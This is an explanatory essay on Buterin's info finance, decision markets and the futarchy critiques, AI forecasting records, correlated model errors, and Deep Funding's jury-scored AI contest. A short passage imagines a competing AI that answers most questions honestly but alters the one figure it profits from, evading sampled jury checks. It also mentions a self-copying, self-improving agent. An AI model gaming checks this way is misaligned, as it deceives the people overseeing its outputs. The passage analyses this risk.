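# Vitalik Buterin's info finance and "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel"

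## Info finance: designing a market to answer a question

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist who co-founded Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep in sync without a central operator. Small programs on it can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. In two essays, Buterin proposed institutions in which competing AIs do most of the analysis and people use a small amount of careful judgement to decide which AIs to believe. He introduced the term "info finance" in the November 2024 essay and the slogan "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel" in the February 2025 essay.

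Both essays belong to d/acc, a wider programme that Buterin set out in late 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that do more to protect people than to help attackers. In a passage that *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) reproduces, he also expressed distrust of rescue plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". In a later essay on the programme, according to the news aggregator CryptoRank, he named prediction markets among the tools that help both when people cooperate and when they are at odds.

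Tools for judging what is true fit this programme because false claims can harm a society, and the obvious defence, an official body that rules on the truth, concentrates the power that Buterin wants to spread. The organisers of a d/acc summit in November 2024 listed "public epistemics" beside biological defence and cryptographic security. They also put the economist Robin Hanson on its *Prediction market panel* at Devcon (2024), Ethereum's developer conference. Nielsen had complained that Buterin never explained how markets would have to change to make safety, a public good they undersupply, profitable. Info finance offers a partial answer for one public good, reliable information.

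### One contract and its price

A prediction market trades contracts that pay out according to a later outcome. For example, a contract might pay $1 if Nicolás Maduro loses power after Venezuela's July 2024 election, and nothing if he keeps it. At a price of 23 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 17 cents on each contract and buys. A trader who puts it at 10% expects to gain 13 cents by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until nobody with money to risk expects to profit by moving it further. If the price settles at 23 cents, readers can take it as a forecast of 23%, provided that enough informed people have traded.

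In *From prediction markets to info finance*, Vitalik Buterin recalled that he had half noticed the protests in Venezuela and assumed that Maduro would falsify the vote count and stay in power, as dictators usually do. Then he saw that people had bet more than $100,000 on Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, at a price that gave Maduro's fall a 23% chance. The price prompted him to read more, and he found that the protests were huge and that the opposition had documented the fraud with surprising skill. Maduro stayed in office, but a single outcome cannot settle whether 23% was the right figure.

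His other example is the night of the 2024 US presidential election. At 3:40 a.m. Eastern time, Polymarket's prices implied a chance above 95% that Donald Trump would win and above 90% that his party would control every branch of government, while many commentators were still giving viewers hope for Kamala Harris. Before the vote, Polymarket had put Trump's chance at about 60%, and other forecasters had put it at about 50%. Buterin rightly gave little weight to that difference. A Trump victory is only 1.2 times as likely under a 60% forecast as under a 50% one, so the result is weak evidence that Polymarket's forecast was better. Its speed on election night is stronger evidence in the market's favor, though it comes from only one night.

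He drew a modest rule from these cases, to read the news and the prices together. Readers have reason to doubt an alarming headline if the price doesn't move, and should find out why if it jumps. Buterin has a personal interest in these markets. He made $58,000 betting on the 2020 election and took part in a $45 million funding round for Polymarket, as The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026) notes.

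### Two steps, three sides

Info finance generalises from these examples. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, a post on an economics blog, quotes Buterin's definition, which is to "start from a fact that you want to know" and then "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information from market participants". Buterin compared this with software that is correct by construction, meaning it is built so that certain errors cannot arise. The market designer likewise fixes the question first, then decides what the contract pays on, who may trade, when trading stops and where the traders' reward comes from.

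He described the result as a three-sided market. Bettors make predictions, readers read them, and the market produces a forecast as a public good, which anyone can use without using it up. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance has a Future!* (2024) quotes his shorter version, "a betting site for the participants and a news site for everyone else", and describes an early attempt to build the news side. Packy McCormick used software to collect odds from Polymarket and background from two AI services. ChatGPT then wrote a script, and an AI read it aloud in McCormick's voice over simple pictures. The blogger learned something from the result. Viewers of such a programme pay the traders nothing, so the market's designer has to fund the traders some other way.

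Buterin conceded that all finance reveals some information. Anyone can learn something about the risk of war from the price of oil, but people also buy oil to use it or to insure themselves against a price rise, and nobody designed the oil market to answer a question about war. The makers of personal tokens, such as those of Bitclout and friend.tech, deliberately put a price on a person's future reputation, and Buterin counted these tokens as a crude form of info finance. But the tokens never pay out on a specific fact, so people buy them hoping to resell them for more, which leads to bubbles. Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets beat social media for truth seeking* reports an exchange in which he said that a contract that must end at either zero or one dollar leaves less room for this. He thought designers could fix personal tokens by working out where their final value should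 come from, and pointed to Hanson's idea of futures on reputation.

The 2024 essay lists several more uses. Markets could identify which published scientific findings to retest, where Buterin judged early experiments successful. They could forecast whether a person will want to buy an advertised product, help moderate social media, or estimate how much credit for each open-source project belongs to the projects it depends on, so that funding need not follow popularity (the idea behind Deep Funding). They could also help a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members govern shared funds through rules and votes on a blockchain. DAOs face more decisions than their members care to vote on. Some members hand their votes to delegates, which concentrates power, and others don't vote, which lets an attacker win when turnout is low. Buterin suggested that markets forecast how the members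 would vote, and that the members vote only occasionally, like a jury that takes too much effort to convene for every decision.

### Decision markets and the trouble with conditional prices

A forecast is most useful to somebody with a choice to make. A decision market compares two possible actions, A and B, by their expected effect on a chosen measure, M. Buterin's version uses three bets: on which action the decision-maker will choose, on the value of M if the choice is A (and zero otherwise), and on the value of M if the choice is B (and zero otherwise). Suppose that M is a score out of 100, that the market gives A a 40% chance, and that the two conditional contracts trade at 28 for A and 36 for B. Dividing each price by the chance of its condition gives

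28 / 0.4 = 70 for A, and 36 / 0.6 = 60 for B.

Traders expect a higher score when action A is taken, even though A's contract is cheaper. An organiser can get the same comparison by cancelling all trades on the action not taken and refunding the money.

Hanson described decision markets in 1999. His slides, *Conditional Markets*, give the example of a government considering moving troops. Traders price the risk of war with and without the move, and the government compares the two. He later proposed futarchy, a form of government in which people vote on the goal, M, and decision markets choose the policy. Buterin has been writing about futarchy since 2014.

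Traders can expect a higher score if an option is chosen without expecting the option to cause it. The best-known objection, made by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, rests on this difference. Suppose Tesla's board is considering whether to dismiss Elon Musk. Traders may believe that a successor would do slightly better and still bid down the share price conditional on his dismissal, because dismissing him would confirm a rumour that the board's chair hates him and would wreck the company to hurt him. The conditional price reflects what the decision would reveal as well as what it would cause. In statistical notation, the market estimates P(A|B), the chance of A when one observes B, but a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A when one brings B about.

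The trouble remains even when the price itself makes the decision, with no board and no hidden motives, as Dynomight showed with an example of two coins. Traders buy contracts on coins A and B. After a week, the organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everybody who bought the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, so A is the better choice by one percentage point. Suppose traders will learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise above A's, the organiser will flip it, and the buyer will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall below A's and the buyer will get a refund. Someone who buys B at a price x therefore gains 0.59 × (1 − x) on average and risks nothing,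 so B is worth buying at any price below $1.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market. As expected, traders bid B far above A, and prices corrected only at the end, after the truth about B was revealed. Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can fix this mispricing as long as low prices void the bets. Payouts cannot depend on what would have happened in the voided cases, so two traders who disagree only about those cases will bid the same.

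In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that both the coin puzzle and a harder variant push the price of B well above the correct 59 cents, and that a naive reader of such prices would decide badly. But he argued that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and somebody then uses that information to decide. He has written about this "decision selection bias" since 1999, and advises breaking the sequence by letting people with inside knowledge of the decision trade and by announcing the moment of decision just before it comes. Where the right moment is uncertain, he suggests holding a new market at each step, with "wait" as a third option. In Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, he added that an organisation could occasionally, at random, decline to make a change it was about to make, which does less harm than making random changes. A commenter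 under Dynomight's post offered a narrower defence, that traders overpay for an unlikely option because they expect their money back, and stop overpaying once their own bids threaten to put the option into effect. On that view, a decision market may still pick the right option even if its prices for the losing options are worthless.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* extends the objection to cases that Hanson thought safe. Its example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, at a small net loss to national welfare. If traders believe that a country approves such projects only when times are good, they will pay more for welfare-if-approved than for welfare-if-rejected, and the bull will be built. The traders' shared belief is enough to cause this, without any outside secret. The essay concedes that the opposite belief would lead to the bull's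 rejection, and that the bias shrinks when everyone already knows the state of the economy. The example therefore shows that a market can settle into a pattern of bad decisions, but there is little evidence of how often real markets would. The essay's main evidence is an internal market at Ford, where employees overpriced unpopular car features, perhaps because they reasoned that management would test only features with some merit. However, Ford never showed some of those features to customers and may have unwound the bets on them, which could explain the same pattern.

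The essay is more convincing on randomness. If an organisation decides 5% of cases by coin flip and uses the price to decide the rest, the bias shrinks by only 5%. If it settles bets only in the random cases, the bias should vanish, but influencing the decision becomes cheap. Suppose 1% of bets settle and officials follow the higher price 80% of the time in the other cases. A contractor bidding for public work could then risk about 160 times the contract's value on propping up its own price before it expected a loss, because it would lose that money only once in 200 decisions. An organiser can help honest traders counter this by running many such markets at once and promising to settle just one, because they can then use the same money in all of them.

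*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that when people use decision markets to govern a token, a proposer can raise the price conditional on approval without creating matching value, and that the remedies require human reviewers. Dynomight advised people to keep running conditional markets and to treat their prices like the results of an observational study, which seems right. The same caution doesn't apply to ordinary prediction markets, because the price of a contract on who won an election doesn't determine whether the contract is voided.

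### Markets with ten dollars in them

Buterin expected AI to help info finance most on small questions, through millions of tiny markets about decisions that individually matter little. Human experts ignore such markets because a few hundred dollars isn't worth days of study, and small markets attract too few careless traders to make winning even that much likely. With AI traders, he argued, a market with $10 of volume might still yield decent information, and any subsidy it needed would be small.

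Hanson's automated market maker makes it possible to work out how small. It is a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone who accepts it. The sponsor picks a number b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. If the program has sold y contracts on "yes" and n on "no", it computes

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and each trader pays the amount by which the trade raises C. Before any trade C equals b × ln 2 and the price is 50%. Say that traders buy y contracts on "yes" and the answer turns out to be yes. The program owes y dollars, and it has collected b × ln(e^(y/b) + 1) − b × ln 2. The first of those two terms is always larger than y, so the loss always stays below b × ln 2. With b at $10 the sponsor can lose at most $6.93 on a question. Ten thousand questions cost at most about $69,300.

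The same formula gives a trader's expected profit. An agent that correctly judges the chance to be 90%, and moves the price there from 50%, earns $3.68 on average. If the evidence supports only 60%, the average profit drops to 20 cents. These sums are too small for a person to live on, but an AI agent could work for them if it spent less than that on research, computing and blockchain fees, and if no rival moved the price first. The subsidy can therefore attract informed trades when good evidence is cheap to find, but it does very little for a question that requires a week of interviews, whether the traders are people or AI agents.

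AI forecasts also have to be accurate, and their record has changed fast. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets a team of its ten best bots against ten professional forecasters. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it was 0.26 in the summer, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, where superforecasters are people with an outstanding forecasting record. On 20 August a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI agents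 held half of the top ten places. de Neufville (2026) reported those standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, where he withdrew his judgement from a year earlier that language models could not compete.

*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, compared 527 forecasters with the market price each could see and found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. A new $10 market has no earlier price, so its AI traders would lack the help these forecasters had. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 Metaculus bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, while a team of the best ten scored 0.26 below. Adding more bots does not help if each has an equal say. A market ought to do better, because agents that forecast badly lose money and therefore influence, but the Metaculus results do not show whether it does.

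### Manipulation, insiders and who pays

Small markets are cheap to distort as well as to run. With b at $10, a trader can push the price of a question from 50% to 90% for about $16. If the true chance is 50%, another trader who pushes it back gains $5.11 on average at the manipulator's expense. The attack therefore acts as an extra subsidy for correcting the price, but this protects the market only if somebody notices. Buterin also warned that, even in large markets, if everyone believed the betting charts completely, anyone with money could manipulate them and nobody would dare to bet the other way.

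Insiders pose the opposite difficulty, since their trades make the price more accurate. The economist Justin Wolfers, who helped build the academic case for freeing prediction markets, recounted in Platypus Economics' *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (2026) how a White House teleprompter operator made about $100,000 on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, by betting on words he was about to scroll up the president's screen. Customers who suspect they are trading against an insider may stop trading. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, reported a worse effect, that accurate prices can expose what a government has good reason to hide. Others have objected that a bet on violence rewards the person who commits it. Hanson's cure for decision selection bias would bring such insiders into the market. The conflict is milder where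 a sponsor subsidizes trading, because an insider's winnings can then come from money set aside to buy information rather than from other customers.

On the big platforms, traders' winnings do come from other customers. Kalshi and Polymarket handled more than $44 billion between them in 2025, and Wolfers put the share of money on sports at roughly 90%. In February 2026 Buterin complained that the industry had settled on sports betting and short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices, which have "dopamine value" but give society no information. He wrote that every such market needs people who lose money to those who know more. At present these are mostly gamblers, and a platform that depends on them has a motive to encourage bad judgement. He saw nothing immoral in winning money from people with foolish opinions, but called the reliance on them "cursed".

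Buterin proposed replacing the gamblers with people who want insurance. Markets would track the prices of categories of goods and services in each region. An AI model on the user's device would analyze the user's spending and assemble a matching basket of contracts, which would pay out when the cost of living rose. As with any insurance, buyers would accept a small expected loss in return for stability, so they would have a sensible reason to lose money to better-informed traders. The Block reported that he thought such baskets could eventually replace currencies tied to the dollar. The plan would not pay for information on every question, a limit he did not address. People will insure themselves against rent and food prices, but hardly anyone needs insurance against the outcome of a minor DAO vote, so small questions like that would still need a sponsor.

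In September 2026 Buterin found a platform he liked better. Trueo, a prediction market that had run since March 2025 on Base, a cheaper network attached to Ethereum, announced that it would move to Ethereum itself. Buterin welcomed it as a contender that was trying to do "interesting and meaningful things with this class of economic primitive", according to The Block's *Onchain prediction market Trueo migrates to Ethereum* (2026). He was praising the company's aims, since the move had not yet happened. Trueo said its priority was a more impartial way to decide, after the event, which side of a bet was right.

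## The case for competing AIs under human direction

Info finance produces forecasts, but somebody still has to set the goals and make the decisions. Buterin took up that problem in the February 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. Democratic bodies spread power and draw on many people's knowledge, but they overload their members with votes, as DAOs do. One vote among ten thousand rarely changes a result, so members gain almost nothing by studying a proposal, and many who vote copy an influencer. A year later, Buterin named attention as the core weakness of DAOs and democracies, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*.

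Buterin proposed that people supply a small amount of careful judgement about what they want, perhaps a few hundred bits, while AIs make the many decisions needed to pursue it. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.) Any AI, or any person working with one, could compete for influence. Futarchy is one such design. Another is distilled human judgement, in which anyone may submit answers to all of a large set of questions, and a jury carefully answers a few of them to decide which submissions count.

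The argument rests on four claims: lasting institutions need visibly fair rules, those rules can stay simple if AIs are participants, checking an answer is easier than finding one, and a little human input is enough to set the direction.

### Credible neutrality

A group could write its members' wishes into one AI's instructions and give it control of the group's money. Buterin expected many groups to do this and thought it would often work well enough. He objected to using it to govern a long-lasting institution, which needs what he had earlier called credible neutrality.

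He explained the term in an essay in the online publication Nakamoto. A mechanism is credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it doesn't favour or disfavour anyone in particular. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" passes, because the rule pays whoever does a defined job for the blockchain. "Bob gets 1000 coins" because the organisers admire his work does not. Participants must also be able to see that everyone else can see the fairness, or they will worry that the others are about to leave. The essay gives four rules for designers:

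1. Don't write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism.
2. Publish the code and let anyone verify that the mechanism follows it.
3. Keep it simple, because every extra setting is a place to hide a favour.
4. Don't change it often, because each change is a new chance to help one's friends.

Buterin scored a language model 0 out of 4. Training gives it preferences about particular people and outcomes, and no one can identify those preferences by reading its published weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The model is also enormously complicated, and the group would have to replace it every few months as AI improved. In practice, whoever chose the replacement would be in charge. In September 2025 he added that using a single AI to hand out money would encourage people to try to manipulate it, as MEXC's *Put Humans Over AI in Crypto Governance* reported. He preferred an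 open market of models, with spot checks that anyone could trigger and a human jury would judge, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*.

But a jury consists of specific people, and the essay cites a committee that divides $1 billion among cancer researchers as an example of a mechanism that isn't neutral. Buterin's defenders can reply that the rules need not name the jurors. If a public rule draws them by lot from a defined group, their opinions are inputs, like votes in an election. Anyone can then verify the draw and the count, even if cryptography hides who gave which answer, and the rule can stay the same for years while the jurors change. Such a jury passes all four tests, although whoever decides who is eligible could still show favouritism. A jury that the organisers pick by hand fails the first test.

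The reply is also incomplete, because the four tests alone don't show that the judges should be human. An organiser could draw a language model by lot from a public list and treat its opinions as inputs too. The better reason for human judges is that the institution exists to serve its members' aims, and the members have the best claim to say what those are. In the Nakamoto essay, Buterin criticised people who reject anything that can't be completely neutral, and he accepted imperfect mechanisms temporarily if they had safeguards, such as an expiry date or an easy way to leave. A hand-picked jury is defensible on those terms as a first experiment.

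### Simple rules, and players with the same faults

Buterin's analogy for the second claim is the market economy. Property law is fairly crude, and the intelligence comes from the businesses that operate under it. In the same way, a short set of rules could stay fixed while the AIs operating under them improved. The rules would favour no model, and he expected the AIs to have different biases.

That expectation is open to doubt. Suppose that n models each estimate the same quantity with equally large errors, and that r is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the error in their average, as a fraction of one model's, is

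r + (1 − r)/n.

With independent errors (r = 0), twenty models reduce the variance to 5% of its original size. With r = 0.77, they reduce it only to 78%, equivalent to about 1.3 independent models. The 0.77 figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

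The problem is probably smaller than this comparison suggests. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 0 or 1. By that measure, two forecasters who rightly put 50% on a series of coin flips would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss by the same amount on every flip. The human figures also come from other studies, and the three models are old.

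Exam questions avoid the difficulty because luck doesn't determine the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is awkward for Buterin because a contest that rewards accuracy will tend to select models that make the same errors.

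Buterin has voiced a similar worry himself. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), he said the world has at most about twenty models "that really are more like three". He complained that developers train on the same data, and that even open models mostly learn from the outputs of a few leading ones.

The best reply is that a contest can choose among the models' answers instead of averaging them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. The best model was right 90.5% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, because the models that failed on a question usually chose the same wrong answer. A jury that checked a sample could identify the best model and beat the vote by about six percentage points. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but to get near that figure the jury would have to know which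 model to believe on each question.

Choosing the best model can't remove an error that all the models make. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three newer models marked 761 pieces of student work from three British universities. All three marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low, and combining their marks did not help. GPT-5.4 did this despite instructions to avoid it. In a funding scheme, the same error would give too much to minor projects and too little to essential ones.

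An open contest offers a remedy that a fixed panel of models lacks. Anyone who notices that the marks are compressed can spread them back out, submit the result and win when the jury checks it. This works only if the jury doesn't share the bias. Spiro found that the models' biases across five subject areas closely resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT (r = 0.87). Five areas are too few to prove much, but the result gives some reason to worry that the jury may share the bias.

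Organisers could also look for diversity directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers from 38 models, much as a computer shrinks a file, to measure how much structure the answers shared. They then counted shared mistakes on ten separate benchmarks, correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was. Shared error beyond chance was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar. The method therefore finds some useful variety, although the underlying rank correlation is weak (−0.216 after controls). A bonus for being different would also complicate the rules, and participants could earn it by giving unusual wrong answers.

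Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a large algorithm that combines many separate ones can perform at least as well as the originals, and often better. If so, accuracy alone gives little reason to keep competing algorithms separate. Buterin's case is stronger on control, because somebody has to decide what goes into the combined system and when to change it, while an open contest lets a newcomer displace the leader without asking permission.

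### What a jury can check

A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute. Buterin wanted institutions to use this difference by having an open market of solvers do the hard part and people only check the results.

The sudoku comparison suits prediction markets fairly well, since anyone can eventually look up who won an election, but it suits questions of credit badly. No later event reveals what share of a program's success belongs to a library it uses, and an answer can't be checked against fixed rules the way a sudoku can. Two people who check a sudoku properly will always agree, but the standard for credit is what careful people think, and they disagree. For example, Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between first and second markers in British psychology degrees that range from 0.47 to 0.93.

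More jurors would reduce the effect of random disagreement. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.47 and their errors are independent, the average scores of two four-person panels should correlate at about 0.78. Adding jurors makes the standard more consistent, but it doesn't correct a prejudice that the jurors share.

In distilled human judgement, jurors answer some of the same questions as the AIs, and the organisers compare the results. Each check may be as hard as solving the problem, so the method doesn't really depend on the sudoku asymmetry. It saves work by sampling. A jury that answers one question in ten does a tenth of the work, and the sample is a fair test as long as the competitors can't tell which questions the jury will choose. Buterin's conclusion still holds on this more modest basis, but a sample supports only a judgement about a competitor's general quality, and the unchecked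 answers may still be wrong.

Having an AI do the checks would save more labour but reintroduce the errors that models share. Kim and colleagues used leading models to grade others and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Each judge also marked down stronger models' correct answers to questions it would have got wrong itself.

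### Whether a few hundred bits are enough

Whether a few hundred bits are enough to govern something depends on what the bits have to do. Picking one submission out of a thousand takes about ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. If jurors answer 300 yes-or-no questions and are right three times in four, each answer carries about 0.19 bits, for a total of about 57 if their mistakes are independent. That is well above the ten needed to choose among a thousand submissions, provided that the questions separate them well.

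The same 57 bits couldn't specify thousands of funding shares from scratch. Nearly all the detail has to come from the AIs, so the jury can only choose among the directions that competitors offer. If every submission undervalues dull maintenance work, the jury can only favour the one that undervalues it least. The claim that a little human input suffices therefore depends on the competitors differing enough, which is the weakest part of the case.

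Buterin saw another advantage, which he called incentive smoothing, in keeping human decisions few and general. It has two parts, named after terms in cryptography. Diffusion means that no single decision greatly affects any one party's interests. Confusion means that the link between a vote and its effect on those interests is hard to work out. His example is the rule of law. A legislature that respects it passes general rules, which separate officials and courts apply, instead of voting to give Alice's company $200 million or fine Bob's company $100 million. Alice then gains much less by bribing a legislator, and she can't be sure what the bribe will get her.

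A juror's answer works similarly if it only helps decide which submission counts, and that submission then sets thousands of payments. But confusion may leave a project that loses money unable to find out why, which conflicts with the demand that everyone can see that the rules are fair. Buterin could answer that the rules remain simple even when their results are hard to predict. Still, a capable AI might work out which answer to buy, so diffusion seems the more dependable protection.

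### Predicting a judgement and sharing its aim

Some supporters of distilled human judgement also present it as a form of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their operators want. They imagine a company in which many models recommend how to divide budgets or whom to promote. Executives decide a few cases themselves, and only the models that best predict those decisions gain influence over the remaining ones. The supporters cite the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants.

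The definition concerns what a system is trying to do, which a prediction score doesn't measure. A burglar may predict a guard's movements perfectly without sharing the guard's aims. Similarly, a model trying only to win the prize money benefits from predicting the executives accurately, including their mistakes. If the executives habitually overlook quiet employees, the highest-scoring model will too, even if the executives would be ashamed to learn of the habit.

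Agreement can also rest on the wrong evidence. Corsi and colleagues point out that two assessors can give the same mark while weighing different things, and they found that the models' marks depended more on features of the language than the human marks did. Such a model looks reliable while good prose and good ideas go together, but it starts to fail when people learn to tailor their writing to it.

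In a narrow setting the difference may matter little. A model with a hidden aim can't do much harm if it only submits a list of answers, and random checks push it towards honest ones. But a competitor could answer nearly everything honestly and alter the one figure it profits from. If the jury checks one question in ten, it will miss that figure 90% of the time, and even when it catches the figure, a single bad answer may barely affect the score. The arrangement is better described as a way to limit and oversee AIs whose aims nobody knows, which is useful but weaker than aligning them.

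### Who steers in 2026

Buterin has continued to argue that humans should direct AI. In February 2026 he rejected an invitation to "work on AGI", meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, because the phrase suggested a race with no chosen direction. His alternative, as summarised in Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, includes using language models to extend human judgement so that older ideas such as futarchy become practical. Traders Union reported that he described AI becoming the government as dystopian.

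The same month, a developer called Sigil announced an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. Buterin replied that "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AIs was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He thought the greater distance produced worthless output now and would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome harmful to humanity as AI grew stronger. In March he asked for software that lets people request changes while the AI is still working.

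This is in tension with the 2025 essay, which valued human input for being rare. A jury that meets once a quarter makes the feedback distance long. The two positions are compatible if the AIs' answers take effect only after the jury has checked its sample, but not if the AIs act continuously between meetings.

In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a conversation from May, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed the danger of relying too much on automated systems and the growing importance of thinking for oneself. This concern applies to the jurors too, because if they asked a chatbot for their answers, the models would in effect be evaluating their own work.

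In November, Buterin backed a slowdown in the race to build AI data centres, as Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check*. Later that month, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticised a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wanted to keep open as an option. Under this "plan C", safety-minded companies race ahead, pause together at the dangerous point, make one AI as safe as they can and release it just before their rivals catch up. Buterin said he had only medium confidence in his views, but he argued that in practice the plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race, since both rely on the good side getting there first. His alternatives include open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Open access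 matters most for the engine and the steering wheel, because a jury can choose only among the AIs that enter the contest. If one company held a decisive lead and kept its best model to itself, its own staff would direct that model.

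## How a small jury chooses among AI answers

In distilled human judgement, a jury answers a small sample of the questions, and its answers determine which competitors to trust. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by a member of the non-profit Ethereum Foundation, gives the example of a teacher with 1,000 assignments to mark. She marks only 100, while several AI models mark all 1,000. She then adopts the marks of whichever model came closest to hers on the 100.

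Deep Funding, which divides money among open-source software projects, follows the same steps. The organisers publish the projects, and each entrant submits a full list of the share of credit that every project deserves. Jurors then judge some of the projects. Entrants don't know in advance which ones, so they have to take care over all of them. Jurors compare projects in pairs, saying which deserves more credit and how many times more, because few people could say whether a software library deserves 2% or 3% of the credit for Ethereum. The organisers score every full list against these comparisons and combine the best ones.

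### Scoring and rewards

Suppose a juror says that project B deserves m times as much credit as project A. If a list gives A the share a and B the share b, its penalty for that comparison is

(ln(b/a) − ln m)².

The 2025 contest used the average of these penalties, as an entrant explains in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. Because of the logarithms, a ratio that is twice the right size gets the same penalty as a ratio that is half the right size.

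Say the juror's multiplier is 4, and two entrants have submitted these lists:

| | A | B | C | B ÷ A | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.480 |
| List 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.050 |
| 20% list 1, 80% list 2 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |

List 2 is much closer to the juror's judgement than list 1, but a mix of 20% list 1 and 80% list 2 matches it exactly. The organisers adopt this mix and divide the reward between the two lists' authors in the same proportions.

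List 1 earns a fifth of the money despite its large penalty because it errs in the opposite direction from list 2. If its author had put B at six times A, the best mix would have left it out. Entrants therefore have a reason to supply what their rivals lack, so the organisers don't need a separate bonus for unusual answers. This also helps reduce the risk that AIs all make the same mistakes.

Entering the same list twice earns nothing extra. If someone enters two copies of list 2, the best mix still has A at 0.12 and B at 0.48, and the copies share the same 80%. A rival who copied the list might take part of that 80%, so entries should stay secret until the deadline. Prizes for the top-ranked entries do reward duplicates, since an entrant who submits the best list twice can take first and second place. Submitting slightly different versions works even better, because each is another chance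 to match the jury by luck. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta gave this as a reason to replace ranked prizes with a market.

Mixing doesn't fully protect against near-copies either. Whoever submitted list 2 could add a version with A at 0.15 and B at 0.45. A 60/40 mix of their two lists then fits the juror perfectly without list 1, so they might collect the whole reward. In *Markets that explain, via markets to pick a best*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that organisers of a related contest would need an expensive way to decide whether one entry is "overly derivative of another".

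The score also excludes any project that the jurors never compare. In the example, a list that gives A 0.012, B 0.048 and C 0.94 gets no penalty, however little C deserves. To prevent this, the comparisons must link every project to the others, at least through a chain, or entrants must be unable to guess which projects the jury will leave out. But if the comparisons link every project, the organisers can calculate all the shares directly from them. Gasquez, in notes also titled *Deep Funding*, asks why they shouldn't do that instead of running a market. This is a good objection for a few dozen projects, but the case for using AIs is stronger for thousands, where no jury could make enough comparisons.

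Squaring the gaps gives great weight to extreme answers. If a juror answers 1,000 times and a list gives 4, the penalty is about 30, more than sixty times the penalty on list 1 above. In the 2026 contest the organisers used the Huber loss, according to an entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, which squares small gaps but makes the penalty for large ones grow only linearly. If the switch comes at a gap of 1, the penalty of 30 falls to about 10. Gasquez objects that the choice of formula greatly affects what entrants and projects receive, and that nobody has specified who makes it or on what grounds. An organiser who picks the formula after seeing the answers could favour particular projects without naming any, so a credibly neutral contest has to fix it beforehand.

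### A market on the jury's verdict

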